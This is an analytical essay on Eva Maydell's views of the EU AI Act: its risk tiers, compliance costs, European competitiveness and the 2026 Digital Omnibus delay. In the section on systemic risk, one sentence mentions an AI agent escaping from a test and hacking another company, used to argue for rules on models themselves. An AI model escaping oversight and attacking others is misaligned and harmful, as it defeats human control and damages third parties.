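That spring Maydell described the Act to a Bulgarian audience as a pyramid, with more scrutiny for riskier uses. She then said that the part in question did not apply to BgGPT, a Bulgarian language model, because it was "not yet as big as ChatGPT", according to the BTA news agency report *MEP Eva Maydell*. Her example does not fit the pyramid because it concerns a model's size, not its use. The law puts the largest models under extra scrutiny even if people use them only for low-risk tasks.

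The trade association DIGITALEUROPE had made this complaint on the night of the deal in *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023), saying that regulating foundation models had turned an approach based on uses "on its head". The legal scholar Martin Ebers develops the complaint more carefully in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper written with support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe. He agrees with Maydell that rules should follow risk and argues that important parts of the Act do not.

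The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Ebers argues that nobody can estimate "systemic" risk this way, because it concerns effects on the market or on society as a whole, and that providers therefore do not know what they must prevent. He calls the computing threshold questionable, since smaller models can be just as risky and much of the risk depends on how people use them. He adds that France and Germany lobbied to keep two start-ups, the French Mistral and the German Aleph Alpha, below the threshold. If so, the threshold protected the kind of company Maydell speaks for but weakened the risk-based approach she praises.

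His point about guidance is weaker now. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, identifies specific systemic risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. These risks also show why regulating only uses is not enough. When an AI agent escapes from a test and hacks another company, no customer has yet given it a purpose, so Article 28a would not have applied. Rules for the model itself might cover such a case, provided that the research exemption does not rule them out. The special tier for large models breaks Maydell's principle of not regulating a technology, but I think the principle was wrong here.

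The tier does better on proportionality. Its heaviest duties fall on the few companies that can afford to train the largest models, and most of these are American. Nagrath (2026) objects to the Act for this reason in the ITIF article *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*. A European start-up that builds on such a model pays none of the compliance costs directly, although its supplier may pass some on or delay releasing new models in Europe.

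Ebers has stronger evidence against the high-risk rules. The Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and relied heavily on public consultations when designing the categories. Parliament and the Council then added further uses with little or no justification. Ebers also faults the Act for weighing risks without considering benefits separately. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by a larger benefit, so a diagnostic system that nobody can fully explain may be acceptable if it is more accurate. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument. Maydell had wanted the Commission to weigh benefits when adding uses to Annex III, and the final Act includes this, but only as one factor among many.

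Some of his criticism applies to Maydell, because the Act takes its definition of AI from the OECD, as she had asked. He considers this definition so broad that it covers almost all software, including predictable programs that need far less supervision. He does not argue only for lighter rules, and points out that some care robots for elderly people fall outside the high-risk group even though they can affect their users' mental health.

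Ebers believes that the Commission can repair much of this through guidelines, standards and changes to the thresholds. Maydell was counting on the same tools when she tied the Act's success to the AI Office. These tools require people who understand the technology. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

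## Competitiveness, delay and simplification, 2024–2026

In her spring 2024 interview with Nover, Maydell said that Europe "has some catching up to do". She said that only 11% of European companies were using AI and that Europeans relied on foreign countries for 80% of their digital products and services. Besides guidance and simpler rules, she wanted a stronger single market and more capital, though changing the AI Act could not supply the capital. That year she also told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that 42% of Europeans lacked basic digital skills and that Europe should "pursue de-regulation in targeted areas", which she did not name.

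### How far behind is Europe?

By May 2025 Maydell's figure for the share of companies using AI had risen to 13%, according to a collection of her speeches kept by Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party. The share has very likely grown since. Neither figure is enough to show that Europe lags, because she gave no American or Chinese figure for comparison.

The gap is easier to see in AI development. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, cites figures from the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Since 2017, 73% of foundation models had come from the United States and 15% from China. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI, against $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the trade association DIGITALEUROPE,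 puts the EU's share of global AI investment at 7.5% in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

In the May 2025 speech, Maydell proposed that Europe invest where it can excel, as it has with ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, rather than try to match the Americans. She said it should stop "chasing the next Nvidia chip". She suggested drawing pension and insurance money into new technology and setting up a public-private investment fund. Above all, she wanted Europe's traditional industries to use AI, because "it's not the inventors but the adopters who lead industrial revolutions". The steps she listed did not include changes to the AI Act.

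If AI adoption matters most, the Act should not be the main obstacle. Maydell said in 2025 that any company could use AI to make its processes more efficient "without being subject to very strict regulations", according to BTA's *Bulgaria Has Everything to Start Creating AI models for Businesses*. A factory that uses AI to schedule repairs, for example, faces almost no duties under the Act. The low share of companies using AI is therefore weak evidence against the Act, though some owners may wrongly believe the strict rules apply to them.

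### Do the rules hold Europe back?

The high-risk rules have never applied, so the cost of complying with them cannot explain an investment gap that already existed in 2023. They could have contributed only if investors expected the burden and put their money elsewhere. The GDPR has applied since 2018, so it could have directly affected investment by 2023. Europe's shortage of venture capital and its divided national markets are older than either law.

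Draghi's report supports part of Maydell's case. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), notes the report's warning that excessive regulatory burdens can put EU companies at a disadvantage. Each new law adds to compliance costs and makes it harder for newcomers to enter a market. This argument concerns EU rules as a whole and does not show how much of the harm comes from the AI Act. Draghi also called for up to €800 billion in extra investment every year, a figure Bonefeld-Dahl also cites.

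Maydell estimates that a company with 50 workers making a high-risk AI product would pay €320,000–600,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, which could consume up to 40% of its profits. The €600,000 figure is doubtful. Her notes break it down into €300,000 a year in operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The operating costs, about half of the "initial" total, would recur every year at twice the annual maximum she gives.

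The lower figure comes from the 2021 study behind the Commission's impact assessment. The biggest expense in that study is a new quality management system. Few of the firms Bonefeld-Dahl writes about would pay the full cost of one, since makers of machines and medical devices already work, she says, under the world's strictest rules for their sectors. But Niestadt reports that the Commission has conceded that several of the costs in its original assessment, which Maydell relied on in 2022, could be higher.

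DIGITALEUROPE estimates that complying with the AI Act costs a total of €3.3 billion a year, and complying with EU cybersecurity law €60.2 billion. If these estimates are roughly right, repealing the whole AI Act would remove only a small part of the burden on European companies.

Bonefeld-Dahl also describes a manufacturer whose production line kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The firm developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but dropped the project after looking at the legal requirements. She does not name the firm or give the cost. A camera that mistakes a worker for an animal could get someone killed, so strict checks are reasonable here, even if the paperwork was excessive. One of the requirements she lists, a data protection impact assessment, comes from the GDPR and would still apply without the AI Act.

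Better evidence comes from *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. It draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025, and a later workshop. The companies generally supported the risk-based approach but struggled to apply it, especially when classifying systems or working out who in the supply chain was responsible. The themes included compliance as a competitive advantage, but also companies avoiding high-risk products, slower development and sceptical investors. This gives some support to Maydell's 2023 warning about investors. However, 15 interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study.

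Csernatoni argues that Europe's main obstacles are a fragmented digital market, too little venture capital willing to take risks, and dependence on foreign cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have nearly 70% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider has 2%. She attributes the American and Chinese lead to state-backed investment, computing power and closer cooperation between government and business, not to looser rules. State backing is a better explanation for China than for the United States, since the $68 billion in her comparison is venture capital, but that figure does support her point about Europe's shortage of such funding.

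She also concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules, "whether justified or not", deters founders and investors. Maydell feared something similar in 2023. The problem is also harder to fix, because investors who avoid Europe because of its reputation may not notice simplifications such as a shorter documentation form.

On this evidence, the AI Act has probably been a minor cause of Europe's lag so far. It could matter much more to a start-up with a single high-risk product, whose viability may depend on one set of duties. Market fragmentation is also partly a regulatory problem, because a firm that sells in several countries may face authorities that interpret the same law differently. Maydell's calls for a stronger single market and for consistent rules therefore overlap.

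### Late guidance and unprepared governments

The BTA interview is undated, but it refers to Parliament's approval of the Act in March "last year", so it dates from 2025. Maydell also spoke of a postponement as still to come, so the interview almost certainly predates the Commission's proposal of 19 November. It most likely took place in autumn, because BTA says that companies including the German software firm SAP and the French AI developer Mistral had called for a halt to the law "a few months ago".

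Maydell said companies were telling her every day that they wanted at least parts of the Act delayed. She blamed the Commission for failing to give "sufficient and timely guidance", and said this had led people to think the law was meant to stop AI in Europe, when the aim had been to create trust. Member states were also late, and by her count only two or three had passed the legislation needed to supervise the Act, while another five had drafts. She expected this to lead to a postponement, but BTA does not quote her as asking for one.

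Small firms made a similar diagnosis in the Commission's consultation that autumn, asking for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law, according to Niestadt. The Act's negotiators, including Maydell, share the blame with the Commission and the national governments, because they fixed August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties without making it depend on the standards being ready.

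### Fines and technological sovereignty

In *Aim of EU’s Digital Regulations Not Fines but Compliance*, a BTA interview online by 28 January 2026, Maydell said nobody should see fines on large technology companies as "money collection". She said Europe used them to make platforms follow its rules, not as tariffs or taxes. She had made the same point in Parliament in October 2025 about the EU's laws on online platforms and digital competition.

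The distinction is sound for fines, because a company can avoid them by obeying the law, while an importer owes a tariff regardless of its conduct. But it doesn't address the complaints that compliance is itself expensive and that the heaviest obligations for general-purpose models fall mostly on American firms.

She also said that legislation and fines alone could not give Europe technological sovereignty, the ability to supply and control the technology it depends on. She said Europe could not make all the semiconductors it needed, or AI models on the scale of ChatGPT, but thought this was "not necessarily a problem". She argued that Europe should find its own model of development, which need not be the American one, and make sure its traditional industries modernised.

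This fits her preference for adopters over inventors, but it is in tension with her 2024 complaint that 80% of digital products and services come from abroad. An American model can make a manufacturer more productive while making it dependent on the supplier's prices and willingness to keep selling in Europe. Csernatoni sees that dependence as a strategic weakness and wants Europe to build more of its own infrastructure. Maydell did not say how much dependence she would accept.

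### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission's reasons for proposing the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 were close to Maydell's complaints. Standards, guidance and national authorities were behind schedule, and Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reports that the Commission also wanted to give companies time to adapt. Without harmonised standards, a small firm loses the simplest way to show that it complies. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) argued that compliance was "not realistically possible" under those conditions.

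The Commission wanted the high-risk duties for Annex III uses to begin six months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were available, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law to begin after 12 months, with a final deadline for each. Parliament preferred fixed dates. The final law sets 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament press release on the final vote.

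Businesses disagreed about which approach gave more certainty. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon and Google, asked for fixed dates, while the small-business association SMEunited wanted the dates linked to standards and official guidance. Linking the dates would give firms instructions before they had to comply, but no fixed deadline to plan for. A five-person firm probably needs the instructions more, since it cannot pay lawyers to predict what the standards will require.

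The omnibus does less for very small firms than the word "simplification" suggests. They already had simplified documentation and more lenient treatment on fines. The omnibus extends these concessions to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm, so firms no longer lose them as soon as they pass that threshold. Very small firms gain 16 more months to comply, a shorter registration form and possibly a place in a new regulatory sandbox.

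The AI Office can now run a sandbox at EU level, with priority for small firms and start-ups, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains. This revives part of the EU sandbox programme that Maydell proposed in 2022. Countries have until 2 August 2027 to open their national sandboxes. If a country waits until then, a firm that joins on the first day will have four months of help before its duties begin.

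The Commission's own estimates, as Niestadt gives them, show where the relief was supposed to come from. The original proposal would have saved businesses up to €429.5 million a year:

- €222.75 million from no longer obliging companies to ensure that their staff understand AI
- €68–204 million from the later start of the high-risk rules
- €2.5 million from the concessions to small mid-caps

At the top of the range, these three items make up almost the whole sum. The savings from the delay end when the rules take effect, and the largest item has little to do with the high-risk duties that Maydell tried to soften in 2022. Parliament had asked for an impact assessment with every proposal, but the Commission did no separate one for these amendments because it considered them technical. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), by a critic who thinks the Act over-regulates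 high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

Some changes go beyond timing. AI in machinery now has to meet only that sector's safety rules, which must offer equivalent protection, so the firm with the night-time camera might decide differently today. Companies may process personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The omnibus also bans AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

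Maydell voted for Parliament's negotiating position on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026). Her vote is little evidence of her own view, because the position passed by 569 votes to 45 with support from most Greens and social democrats. She appears to have made no public statement about the omnibus. Her group, the EPP, backed the final text on 16 June by 167 votes to none, with one abstention, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Her EPP colleagues Arba Kokalari, who negotiated for Parliament, and Axel Voss made the public case for it. In the EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI*, Voss gives the aim as "fewer overlapping rules and lower costs for companies".

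### Who gains from the delay?

The most serious objection concerns systems already on sale when the rules start. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that under Article 111 of the Act, these systems must comply only if their makers significantly change them. Article 111 also requires high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are changed. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that hiring software sold before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Soares wrote in April, before the negotiators agreed on the final text.

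The original Act already had this exemption, but the delay gives firms 16 more months to use it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament, warned that firms would have an incentive to rush their riskiest products to market. That incentive is real, but its strength depends on how long a product can go without a significant change. Recruitment software that never gets a new model will soon be worse than its competitors. Firms that rely on the exemption also face a new uncertainty, because it is hard to say in advance which updates count as significant. Discrimination and data protection law would still protect job applicants, but they would lack the testing and documentation that could help them prove their case.

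The exemption could also work against the companies Maydell wants to help. Suppose one firm launches a CV-sorting tool in 2027 and another launches a similar tool in 2028. The second firm has to pay for documentation, risk management and a quality system, while the first can avoid these costs as long as it doesn't change its product much. Large companies have more products already on the market, so they would probably benefit most.

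A delay was still better than enforcing the rules on time. In August 2026 firms would have had to guess what the missing standards would require, and some would have had no national authority to ask. But the omnibus did not enter into force until 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That was six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin, so any firm that wanted to be ready on time had to prepare without knowing whether the deadline would change.

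Firms that did prepare have not wasted all their work, because good test data and proper records make for a better product, and customers may pay for evidence that a tool is fair. But these firms bore costs that their less careful competitors have so far avoided, and the omnibus does not compensate them. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *AI Omnibus deal* that the Commission should have supplied guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening the law. Maydell had also asked for timely guidance, but by the vote it was too late for guidance alone to save the August deadline.

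The next deadline will be harder to make credible. Hacker and colleagues found "calculated non-compliance" among companies' responses to the Act even before the Commission proposed any delay. A company that expects a second postponement has good reason to put off its preparations again, and there may be one if the standards are late again.
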